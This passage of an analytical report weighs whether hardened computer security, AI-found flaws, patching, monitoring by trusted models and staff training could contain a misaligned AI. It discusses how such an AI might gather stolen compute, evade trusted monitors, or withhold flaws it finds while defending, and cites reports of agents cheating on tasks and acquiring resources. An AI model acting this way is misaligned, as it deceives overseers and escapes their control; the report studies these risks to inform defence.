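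The attack matters because the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the lattice than it does for older attacks. Suppose, ignoring many details, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes n^(log₂ n), where n is the size of the lattice. If designers double n from 256 to 512, the old attack goes from 2^256 steps to 2^512, but the new one goes only from 2^64 to 2^81. Making the lattice larger then adds much less security than the designers expected.

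However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the new attack needs far more computation against the actual standards than older attacks that are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The standards also keep n at 256 and add strength by using more components, which is not the kind of growth the attack handles best. Ryan's review for the security firm Trail of Bits, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), also concluded that the results don't break lattice cryptography.

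CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether that will make it practical. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to speed up their transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

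Anthropic also found no better way for ordinary computers to attack the main lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The panel counted this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. A failed attack is stronger evidence of security when the attacker is more capable, so AI can strengthen the case for a scheme as well as weaken it.

### The unpublished findings

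Two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that American AI companies had reported separate discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and have brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

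Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner, so its support is an expert endorsement rather than a fully independent discovery of the same flaw.

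Nobody has officially said which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that Bruce Schneier heard the same about one such curve from a source he considers reliable. But the guidance also has a less alarming reading, because, as Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds*, it doesn't call the listed algorithms weakened, and the NSA doesn't currently approve any of them for national security systems anyway. "Broken" can also mean only that an attack is faster than the designers intended, even if it still takes too much computation to run in practice.

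### Security that rests on unproved hardness

These events strongly support the claim that AI attackers find flaws people miss. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, and the algorithms in the unpublished findings were already protecting real systems. The guarantees that failed had depended on the hope that no shortcuts existed, and the models found some. No one found an error in a valid proof or guessed a long random key.

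Many cryptographic schemes come with security proofs, but the proofs are conditional. They show that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve some other problem that experts believe is hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) gives the example of a 2012 proof for a structured-lattice problem called ring-LWE. The proof assumes that certain problems about ideal lattices are hard, and the blog argues that no expert would now advise relying on that assumption. Even a flawless proof may not protect anyone once its assumptions become doubtful. The machine-checked proofs about Signal also depend on hardness assumptions.

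Even well-established assumptions can turn out to be false. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had built on this conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems for about 25 years. The attacks take only slightly less than exponential time, so their practical effect is still small.

Confidence in an unproved assumption comes mostly from failed attempts to break it. Decades of failure by human experts are good evidence that human attackers will keep failing, but much weaker evidence that an AI better at mathematics will fail too. Each new generation of models therefore makes the assumption uncertain again, and a few months of testing with one model may provide little evidence about the next.

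A broken algorithm is also a flaw shared by every machine that uses it, whatever the operating system, and a small patch can't fix it. One remedy the panel recommends is a hybrid of two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had an independent 10% chance of being broken in the next decade, the chance of both being broken would be 1%. The true figure is probably higher, because a single new mathematical idea might break both.

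In 2026, AI companies' unreleased models found these weaknesses, and the companies told the government. A misaligned model in the same position might have hidden what it found. It would still have needed a practical attack and a way to carry it out from its developer's servers, and there is no public evidence that any model had either.

Cryptographers had prepared for quantum computers, so defenders already had replacement standards and were partly prepared for AI. According to Martin, post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

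### Speed, and limits that need no response

The veteran objected that barriers meant to delay an intruder only work if the intruder takes about as long as a human to pass each one. An AI that needs only seconds per barrier will get past them all before anyone has read the first alert. The veteran also doubted automated responses, because attackers can sometimes trigger them for their own purposes.

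Late-2026 systems are not yet that fast. GPT-6.2 Astra needed hours to complete Zero Energy, and the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted days. A well-staffed company that notices such an attack has time to act.

Defending everyone at once is harder. In October 2026, hacking surged because of newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. In an early assessment written two days after the news broke, *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, Häggström (2026) traces this to the abilities of leading AI models and calls it probably the worst few days for cybersecurity so far. Millions of site owners can't all install a fix before a fast attacker exploits the flaw.

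Some defences don't require anyone to respond to an attack. Suppose an account has a six-digit code and the system accepts ten guesses an hour. Trying all million codes takes 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and an attacker that thinks a thousand times faster gains nothing because it still has to wait. Permissions, limits on outgoing data and compulsory delays on large bank transfers work in a similar way. Speed helps an attacker much less against limits that are already in place than against people who have to notice and act, where it is a decisive advantage.

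### When any computer will do

The limit on guesses protects a single account very well but a large group of accounts much less. If the AI makes ten guesses an hour at each of 100,000 accounts, it makes a million guesses an hour and gets into about one account every hour. It can't choose which one, so how much this helps it depends on whether it needs a particular account.

An AI that needs raw compute can use any machine with suitable chips. Suppose it needs 1% of the world's supply. If defenders perfectly secure 90% of the chips, the rest still contains ten times what the AI needs. Hardening keeps it from getting enough only once more than 99% are secure. An AI that is trying to get as many chips as possible can get fewer each time an owner improves security. The veteran's conclusion that everything has to be hardened first is therefore right for an AI with modest needs, but too strong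 for one that would take every chip it could.

Chip ownership also matters, because a handful of cloud companies own much of the hardware that can run a leading model. Suppose that ten providers have 80% of suitable chips and 2,000 smaller owners share the rest equally. Securing the ten providers removes 80% of the supply, compared with 0.1% for securing ten of the small owners. The AI can still collect its 1%, but it now has to break into 100 small owners instead of taking part of one provider's stock. If each break-in carries a 1% chance that somebody traces it and gets the AI shut down everywhere, the AI has only a 37% chance of completing all 100.

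Providers would have to protect more than their own machines to get this benefit. An AI that steals a customer's login can rent chips without breaking into the provider, so one poorly secured customer among thousands may be enough to give it access. Spending limits and checks on unusual orders would help.

Money is harder to defend because almost every business has some, no small group holds most of it, and an AI could do a lot with a tiny fraction. Hardening the largest banks would mostly lead a thief to steal from other targets.

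### When only one system will do

Other goals require breaching a particular system, such as one country's power grid or the network that controls its weapons. Weak computers elsewhere are then useful only as a route into that system. Whether an attacker needs a particular bank depends on the goal. A thief can rob a different bank, but an attacker trying to stop a country's payments has to breach the banks that process them.

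The weakest-target problem still applies within a single target. A grid operator has contractors, suppliers and forgotten remote connections, and an attacker will look for the least secure of them. But the operator can list its own connections and close some, which nobody can do for the whole internet. A weapons network can also do without many connections that a bank needs to stay in business.

Hardening a few targets therefore makes sense when the target has no substitute or when a few owners hold most of a resource. Officials and companies took roughly this approach in December. NIST put critical systems first, and Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish work on their own critical systems early. A misaligned AI would still be able to commit many small thefts, but this approach could keep it out of the systems where a breach would do the most damage.

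### Attacks that nobody modelled

All of this assumes that defenders know roughly what an attack looks like. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would use methods they don't recognise. He gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone from a thousand years ago could study the complete design and still not expect cold air to come out, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody then knew. Defenders who list every attack they can imagine would similarly miss those that depend on principles they don't know.

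Rowhammer and Spectre, both discovered by people, were mild versions of this. They exploited physical effects that software proofs had left out. One respondent to Darmani expected such leaks to remain exploitable until physics is completely understood. Defences may also have gaps where human attackers have little to gain. Rival states, for example, have little reason to protect anything that neither would ever want to destroy, but a misaligned AI might be willing to destroy it.

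Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, also expects AI hacking to go well beyond computer code without any major breakthrough in AI. Schneier has long used the word "hack" for loopholes in tax law and financial rules as well, and secure software doesn't close those loopholes.

The events of 2026 are weaker evidence for unmodelled attacks than they may seem. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, sees the cryptographic findings as an illustration that AI will work things out in ways people don't anticipate. Although the particular shortcuts were a surprise, cryptographers already worried about faster attack algorithms, which is why they recommend hybrids and systems that can switch algorithms quickly.

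Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien cite other events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name. They say that Anthropic had stumbled on state-level hacking ability by March, and that groups of agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. These events are closer to the behaviour in premise 1 than the companies' first accounts suggested. They show that developers can fail to foresee what their models will do, but the known break-ins used leaked passwords and software flaws, which are familiar methods.

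Yudkowsky would not expect today's models to show anything stranger. He often compares a superintelligence to a strong chess program, which anyone can predict will win even though nobody can predict its moves. The comparison works because chess programs have beaten people in countless games that started level. A grandmaster who starts with an extra queen should still beat the best program, so a large enough advantage can outweigh greater skill. Nobody knows how large an advantage hardening gives defenders, or how large it would need to be.

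An attack needs some channel, such as a network connection, a shared chip or a person who reads the AI's messages. Defenders who remove a channel block every attack that depends on it, including those nobody has thought of. This is close to Yudkowsky's own advice about security, which is to rely on fewer assumptions instead of adding a countermeasure for each imagined attack. For instance, if a website stores passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, its users' safety depends less on nobody ever stealing the file. The approach is limited because an AI with no channels is useless, and an AI that can manipulate people may need only one.

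### How superhuman the attacker has to be

An AI that is somewhat better than the best human teams at hacking and mathematics, and can run as thousands of copies, would find flaws that people miss, as late-2026 models already do. It would act too fast for any defence that depends on a person reacting within minutes, and it would find enough weak targets to steal money and some compute. It might also discover a new physical leak or a faster algorithm. These abilities would be enough to defeat most organisations' security.

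Superhuman skill is not enough to defeat every defence. A superhuman AI can't exploit a flaw that a correct proof has ruled out or shorten a delay imposed on everyone, and breaking into weak computers elsewhere doesn't give it control of a well-isolated weapons network. It would have to find a way around each of these defences, and it might fail.

The claim that no defence would hold assumes an attacker that can always find a way around it that nobody has thought of, whether through physics, people or mathematics. Even that attacker couldn't guess a random 128-bit key, but it wouldn't need to. Experiments with current models can't show whether such an AI is possible, because a defence that stops those models might still fail against a far stronger one. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should build such an AI. Against any weaker attacker, the outcome still depends on which systems people harden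 and whether they finish in time.

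## Whether defenders using AI can keep pace

A model that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who maintain the software, so better AI could help either side more than the other.

Researchers discuss this as the offence-defence balance, which Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, informally define as the relative ease of attacking and defending. A common measure compares what the two sides must spend. If it takes $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. The ratio depends on who is attacking whom and why, so cybersecurity has no single balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is very useful to ask which side is ahead, because the goal is to help defence either way. That is sensible advice for policy, but premise 3 requires that, before a misaligned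 AI appears, defences become good enough to stop or hinder it.

### A finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main point is that the balance can shift when both sides invest more, even if neither gains on the other. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defenders find D and fix them. If the two sides search independently, each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − D)/N of being one the defenders missed. The attacker can therefore expect this many zero-days:

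A × (N − D)/N

The table shows what happens with 100 flaws when both sides find equally many.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance that it has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defenders have found more than half the flaws, most of what the attacker finds is already fixed. The defenders don't have to match the attacker's effort. An attacker that finds five flaws for every one the defenders find would have 80 zero-days at its peak, but would end up with none if the defenders eventually found every flaw.

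The last column, however, shows that an attacker that needs only one zero-day almost certainly has it, even when defenders have found 99 flaws out of 100. Reducing the number of zero-days from 25 to 9 still helps if an attack needs several flaws in a row, or one in a particular program.

The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defenders. In the extreme case, defenders who run the attacker's AI model first will find everything the attacker would have found.

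It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that new features, and even security fixes, can introduce them. If developers add 20 flaws a month and defenders remove 10% of the total, the number of flaws settles at 200, where defenders remove 20 a month. If AI helps defenders remove 50% a month, the number settles at 40. But if AI also leads developers to write five times as much code of the same quality, it rises back to 200. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find a large majority of flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

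Older research also gives a reason to doubt that defenders can use up the supply of flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla examined how often people found flaws in existing software. The data could not rule out a constant rate over long periods, in which case years of searching had barely reduced the number left. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can explain this, because human searchers may have found such a small share of the flaws that the decline was too slight to see. AI searches much more thoroughly, so it could bring defenders to the point in the model where searching substantially reduces the number of flaws left.

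### What defenders can do that attackers can't

A company can read the source code of its own software, while outsiders often have only the finished program, unless the software is open source. The company can also search for flaws before release. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed. Google found it with AI, and it was fixed before the affected version was released, so attackers could not use it against the public.

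Martin reports that the NCSC, in its 2026 annual report, expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders because they run the systems under attack. They can add monitoring, change how the systems work and decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency warns that this takes investment and clear direction. In one British government project, a four-week trial of AI grew into a search of live networks that found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

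The best controlled evidence on automated repair comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe the final, held in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source projects, most modelled on flaws people had already found. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit. A patch earned up to three times as many points as a demonstration that a flaw existed, and slower submissions earned fewer points.

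Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. News reports such as CyberScoop's gave lower figures, 77% and 61%, because DARPA had at first counted 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%.

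The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs, which is a concern because much basic software, including operating systems, is written in C.

These results are more than a year old, and models have become much better at finding flaws since then. But the competition also made defence look easier than it is. The totals combine seven systems, so a company using any one of them would probably have found fewer flaws. The organisers supplied the test programs needed to trigger the flaws. The competition also went only as far as getting patches to pass their tests, and in practice a patch doesn't protect users until they install it.

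### More than a thousand fixes in a month

By 2026, AI was finding far more flaws in important software. The head of the NCSC said the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, while each new version used to fix about 500. In November, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that people were already discussing a third of those flaws publicly, where attackers could read about them.

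Not all of these fixes matter much. The kernel project published 432 vulnerabilities over two days in July, but SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that almost any bug that could affect security counts as one. Many of the flaws found by AI are in code that few machines run, and some reports describe flaws that don't exist. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" and estimated that between a third and a half of 648 recent changes were low-priority work prompted by AI.

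The number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain. The overlap between separate searches would give a better estimate. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, each is finding about half of what is there, so the total is probably about 200. If only five are the same, the total is nearer 2,000. Similar AI tools would find more of the same flaws than independent searches do, so this estimate would be too low, and defenders could think they were almost finished when they weren't.

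### Getting the fixes installed

Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that organisations take 243 days on average to patch a vulnerability. Over the past five years, the time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first confirmed use by attackers has fallen from about ten months to three hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the fastest attacker in the world against the average defender, and most companies won't face an attack three hours after a disclosure. However, an AI that can attack thousands of companies at once would bring the time a typical company has to patch closer to three hours.

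A surge in fixes can hurt organisations that install them slowly. Suppose the freight company learns of one serious flaw in its software each month. If it takes 243 days to install each fix, it has about eight known, unfixed flaws at any time. If AI triples the rate of discovery, that number rises to about 24, and attackers can read about all of them. For a company that installs fixes within two weeks, the average would rise only from about 0.5 to 1.4.

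Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, according to a government survey cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, thinks it is becoming impractical to review every kernel flaw separately. He suggests updating all machines weekly instead, but concedes that large organisations often have long testing procedures and contracts that make this difficult. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). On 1 December the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to patch within hours and to expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

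Healey expects AI defences to leave out much industrial equipment, hospital hardware, satellites and home routers. He thinks defenders may eventually come out ahead, but only after some very bad years. Until then, he expects the benefits to go mainly to a small group of well-funded organisations and to customers of the large technology platforms.

Defenders have recovered from such a period before. In January 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer scanned over 90% of the internet in less than ten minutes and infected nearly every vulnerable machine. After a series of such worms, pressure from customers and governments led Microsoft to stop developing new Windows features for two months while it retrained 8,500 employees in writing secure software. Widespread vulnerability then declined, but the worms had already cost the world economy an estimated $250 billion.

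If patches can't keep up, it may be better to spend money on removing intruders than on finding more flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who chooses how much to spend on finding flaws and on responding to intrusions, after which the attacker decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best by spending nothing extra on finding flaws and more than doubling the speed of response. Compared with spending only on finding flaws, this reduces the expected time under an intruder's control by about 60% and the defender's total costs by 38%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. The conclusion applies better to stolen compute than to stolen money, because an AI loses the compute when the owner shuts it out but may keep the money.

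### Why attackers can automate more freely

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI agents the way attackers can. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal. If nothing bad happens after someone changes a firewall rule, the rule may have stopped an attack or there may not have been one.

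Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. As Martin recounts the argument, a failed attack may have no further consequences, but a bad patch can cut off remote access for a whole company. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon suggests judging an automated action by how far its effects reach, how serious and predictable they are, how critical the system is and whether the action can be undone. He advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports of new threats, rather than wait for AI agents to protect them.

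The argument is strongest for defending live networks, which is what a company under attack needs most urgently. It is weaker for repairing software before release, where an agent can check that a patch stops the crash and that the program still passes its tests, much as the AI Cyber Challenge did. AI-written proofs give even clearer feedback, because a checker either accepts or rejects them.

A misaligned AI also has more to lose from a failed attack than the attackers Chismon has in mind, such as criminals abroad. An AI hiding from its developer could be shut down after one traced failure, so, like defenders, it would have to weigh its actions carefully. This makes the two sides more equal, but only if victims can trace attacks and someone can act on what they find.

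### A head start for defenders

Several proposals would give defenders the strongest models first. A developer might let the maintainers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services use a new model for a few months before selling it to everyone. The maintainers could fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a model as good.

If defenders got early access to AI models, their head start would have to be long enough for people to install the fixes. In AISI's tests, one freely available model was less than seven months behind a leading one, while the average time to patch is about eight months. So even if maintainers fixed everything on the first day, many organisations would still be vulnerable when other attackers caught up. Early access would give much better protection to cloud providers that update their machines within days.

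Defenders can also lose access to AI models. Healey mentions a brief federal shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and expects most countries to depend on American or Chinese companies for this kind of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing better defensive models may also improve attacks.

Early access to a new model gives defenders a lead over outsiders, who have to wait for it, but not over the model itself. If the developer's newest model is misaligned, the attacker is the strongest AI available from the day it is trained, and defenders have to use either that same model or a weaker one.

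### Using up the easy gains

Some alignment researchers propose more broadly that trusted AI systems should take the easy gains before a misaligned one can. If the trusted systems find and fix vulnerable computers first, a later AI will have few left to take over. Similarly, an AI that starts trading after others have exploited every obvious bargain will make less money.

The usual reply is that an intelligent adversary looks for the weakest point. If trusted AIs secure nine hundred of a thousand vulnerable companies, a misaligned AI that needs to break into any twenty can still do so. Critics add that a more efficient economy may be more fragile, so successful break-ins could cause more damage.

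Defenders can partly counter this by looking for the weakest points too. If a trusted AI ranks the thousand companies by how easy they are to break into and secures the easiest first, the last hundred left to secure will be the ones that were hardest to break into from the start. The misaligned AI then has to use more resources and risk detection more often, although it may still succeed.

But a trusted AI usually can't do this without the owners' permission, and the owners of the weakest computers are often the least likely to respond. One version of the proposal accepts, as a last resort, that trusted AIs might break into vulnerable machines before hostile ones do. In a more limited case, American law enforcement obtained a court order to enter victims' computers and remove malware after a group linked to China had compromised tens of thousands of machines. Healey calls the order unprecedented.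 The operation didn't fix the flaw that had let the intruders in, and fixing such flaws for millions of owners in many countries would need far wider legal powers.

The easy-gains argument is therefore fairly convincing for cloud platforms and widely used software, where one owner can fix millions of machines. It holds for scattered, neglected computers only if their owners cooperate, which they have rarely done, or if governments gain powers that none now has.

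### AI guards inside the developer

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, makes a different case for optimism in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. He proposes using AI to make strict security rules practical inside an organisation such as an AI developer, mainly to protect it from its own staff and anyone impersonating them. He leaves aside the search for software flaws.

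- An AI could read every command that staff enter, block the most suspicious ones and send others to a person for review. Companies can't afford to have people check everything.
- An AI could do sensitive jobs itself. Staff would ask for a change in plain English and would no longer have direct access to the system. It is probably harder to hide an attack in such a request than in a carefully written command.
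- An AI could write very detailed permissions, so that each program can do only what its task requires.
- An AI could investigate every automatic alert, including the many that analysts have no time for.

AI could make SELinux, with its detailed permissions, practical for administrators who now switch it off. Shlegeris notes that SELinux is very tedious to configure, but tedium wouldn't stop an AI from writing a hundred lines of rules and correcting them until a program ran. A kernel flaw would still let an attacker bypass the rules.

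Chismon's worry about breaking live systems applies less here. If an AI wrongly blocks a researcher's command, the researcher loses a few minutes while somebody checks it. Wrongly blocking payments at a bank would be much more serious.

The same methods could constrain a misaligned AI if the developer treats its newest model as the possible spy and has a trusted model watch it. Shlegeris thinks a model would be in a worse position than a human spy in one respect. A spy can use public models at home to practise fooling the monitor, but the developer can watch a model all the time. An attack that needs many attempts to succeed will fail if the developer catches the first one.

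Shlegeris is very unsure how much all this would reduce security risk overall, but he thinks it could drastically reduce the risk of insiders copying large amounts of data and might do the same for rogue deployments. The narrowest scope of hardening matters most for these two dangers. A developer could adopt the measures without waiting for anyone else, but AI developers were not planning to when he wrote.

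### If the defending AI is misaligned

Shlegeris assumes for most of his argument that the AIs guarding a system are not trying to undermine its defences. If they are, using AI to harden security could give a misaligned AI much of the access and information it would otherwise have to steal. A model that searches for flaws sees the source code and learns about the flaws before anyone else, and one that manages permissions controls everyone's access, including its own.

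Such an AI could do nearly all of its work honestly. If it found 10,000 flaws and reported 9,900, its users would be much more secure, but it would still have 100 flaws that nobody else knew about. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders benefit when they find the same flaws as the attacker, because they fix what they find. That benefit disappears if the attacker decides which flaws the defenders hear about.

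A second model could search the same code, but models from the same developer may share goals or blind spots. Even if the second model found 80% of the hidden flaws, 20% would remain. The developer could also test the first model again on code containing a flaw it hadn't reported. If the model easily found the flaw this time, that would suggest it had deliberately withheld it before. Shlegeris expects that developers worried about scheming models would need other measures as well, mostly sting operations that tempt a model to misbehave while they watch.

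Maintainers are already short of time, which limits how well they can check the AI's patches. If they can't keep up with accidental mistakes in a thousand fixes a month, they are unlikely to notice one deliberate flaw among them. Checks that don't depend on trusting the AI, such as proof checkers, are more useful.

Relying on a few AI companies for defence makes this problem worse. Healey expects AI defence to work best when it is centralised, and Britain is planning a national network of defensive agents called Cyber Shield. If one model protected thousands of organisations and turned out to be misaligned, it would already have access to all of them. Using different models and giving each only the access required for its task would be somewhat less efficient but would limit the damage.

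### What has to happen first

For any particular flaw, hardening arrives in time if

time to find + time to fix + time to install < lead

where the lead is the time between the day defenders have a trusted AI that can find the flaw and the day a misaligned AI can use it. AI has greatly shortened the first two. The third still depends largely on people, and for many organisations it is now by far the longest.

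The attacker also improves while people install fixes. AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 7% in two weeks and more than triples in the 243 days an average organisation takes to patch. An organisation that patches slowly is therefore using fixes found by an older model against a much stronger attacker.

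If the most capable model is the misaligned one, defenders may have no lead, or a negative one, on flaws that only it can find. Working faster would not be enough, so they would have to rely on measures that work even when they have not found the flaw. Disconnecting a system, limiting outgoing data and proving that a component has no flaws of a certain kind all remain useful when a better model arrives. These measures take longer to put in place than a patch, so defenders have to start while the models they trust are still the strongest.

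Timing therefore favours hardening in the places that a few capable organisations control. An AI developer can patch its own servers the same day and set up monitoring by a trusted model before it trains a stronger one. A large cloud provider can update most of its machines within weeks. For computers in general, defenders would need a lead of more than eight months just to cover the average delay. No lead would be long enough for an old hospital scanner that no longer gets updates.

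## Deceived staff and willing insiders

Even if defenders finish in time and an AI can find no flaw in any software it reaches, the people who use that software could still let the AI in. One respondent to Darmani thought removing technical vulnerabilities would change little, because even ordinary people easily talk others into bypassing security. Another expected removing them to eliminate a large part of the attack surface, but would have felt much better about experiments with unaligned AI if humans also became immune to manipulation.

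At the freight company, an attacker might trick a payroll clerk into typing a password into a fake login page. A dispatcher might befriend someone posing as a supplier online and, after a few months, install a program the supplier recommends. An administrator with debts might sell access. Warnings and checks can help the clerk and the dispatcher, who would stop if they knew the truth. Because the administrator is acting knowingly, the company has to limit what any administrator can do alone.

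### One wrong click

Phishing emails try to get the reader to open a harmful link or reveal a secret. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of AI's skill at phishing, with 101 volunteers. An AI system looked up some of the volunteers online and wrote each of them a tailored email. Of this group, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. In a control group that got ordinary spam, only 12% clicked.

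With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI's emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had less reason than usual to be suspicious. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same click rates and is not evidence about newer models.

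*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates in a much larger trial, run with a German university that was training its 7,741 employees to recognise phishing. Given an email address, small AI models searched the web for its owner and wrote a personal message. A researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, with seven minutes for each.

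| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate. Part of that difference arose because most of the generic emails went to employees with no information about them online, who clicked less. Among employees with information online, about 6% clicked on generic emails, so personalisation probably raised the rate by a factor of about 1.7.

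Leading models would probably do better than 10%, because the models tested were small enough to run on one graphics card and the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The researcher's result also shows plenty of room to improve. The university let the emails past its spam filter, but this probably mattered little, since the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails it checked.

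The AI's personalised emails cost about three cents each, so an attacker could write to all 200 employees of the freight company for six dollars. At a 10% click rate, about 20 would click. Generic emails would still get about seven clicks, and the chance that nobody clicked on one would be only about one in 2,000. Personalisation therefore matters much less to an attacker who can use any employee than to one who needs a particular administrator.

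After clicking a link, the victim usually still has to enter a password, approve a login or run a program to give anything away, and Czybik and colleagues measured none of these steps. Other studies don't even measure clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written emails as realistic and not very suspicious, especially when the emails were personal and seemed to come from a credible sender, but the participants were judging examples and had nothing to lose.

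### A meeting with one real person

In January 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup joined a video call in which all the other participants were fakes, impersonating the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had used public video and audio of the people they impersonated (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

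The employee had been suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. Fortune (2024) reports that he discovered the fraud only when he checked with the head office in Britain, and that about a week passed between the first contact and the company's own enquiries. The same check before the first transfer would have saved all the money.

The attackers were people, and they didn't have to break into any of Arup's software. They also defeated a precaution that many employees would consider sensible, that of checking whether colleagues agree. To the employee, it must have looked as if several people had already approved the payments.

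Listening more carefully would probably not have helped. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people could not reliably tell AI-generated scam calls from recordings of humans. They mistook AI voices with breathing and hesitations for real people, and some thought monotonous human voices were artificial. Calling the chief financial officer back on a number from the company directory doesn't require staff to recognize a fake voice.

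### Persuasion over days and months

Some attackers spend weeks winning a person's trust before they ask for anything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studies romance-baiting, in which fraudsters form a relationship with a victim and then recommend a fake investment. The paper draws on interviews with 145 insiders. About 87% of the gangs' workforce handled the early conversations, which are mostly scripted text and so fairly easy to automate. The gangs left the final request for money to their most experienced people.

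The researchers then tested how well an AI could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. Both partners kept to friendly conversation, following an agenda based on real scams. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers installed it for the AI and four for the human.

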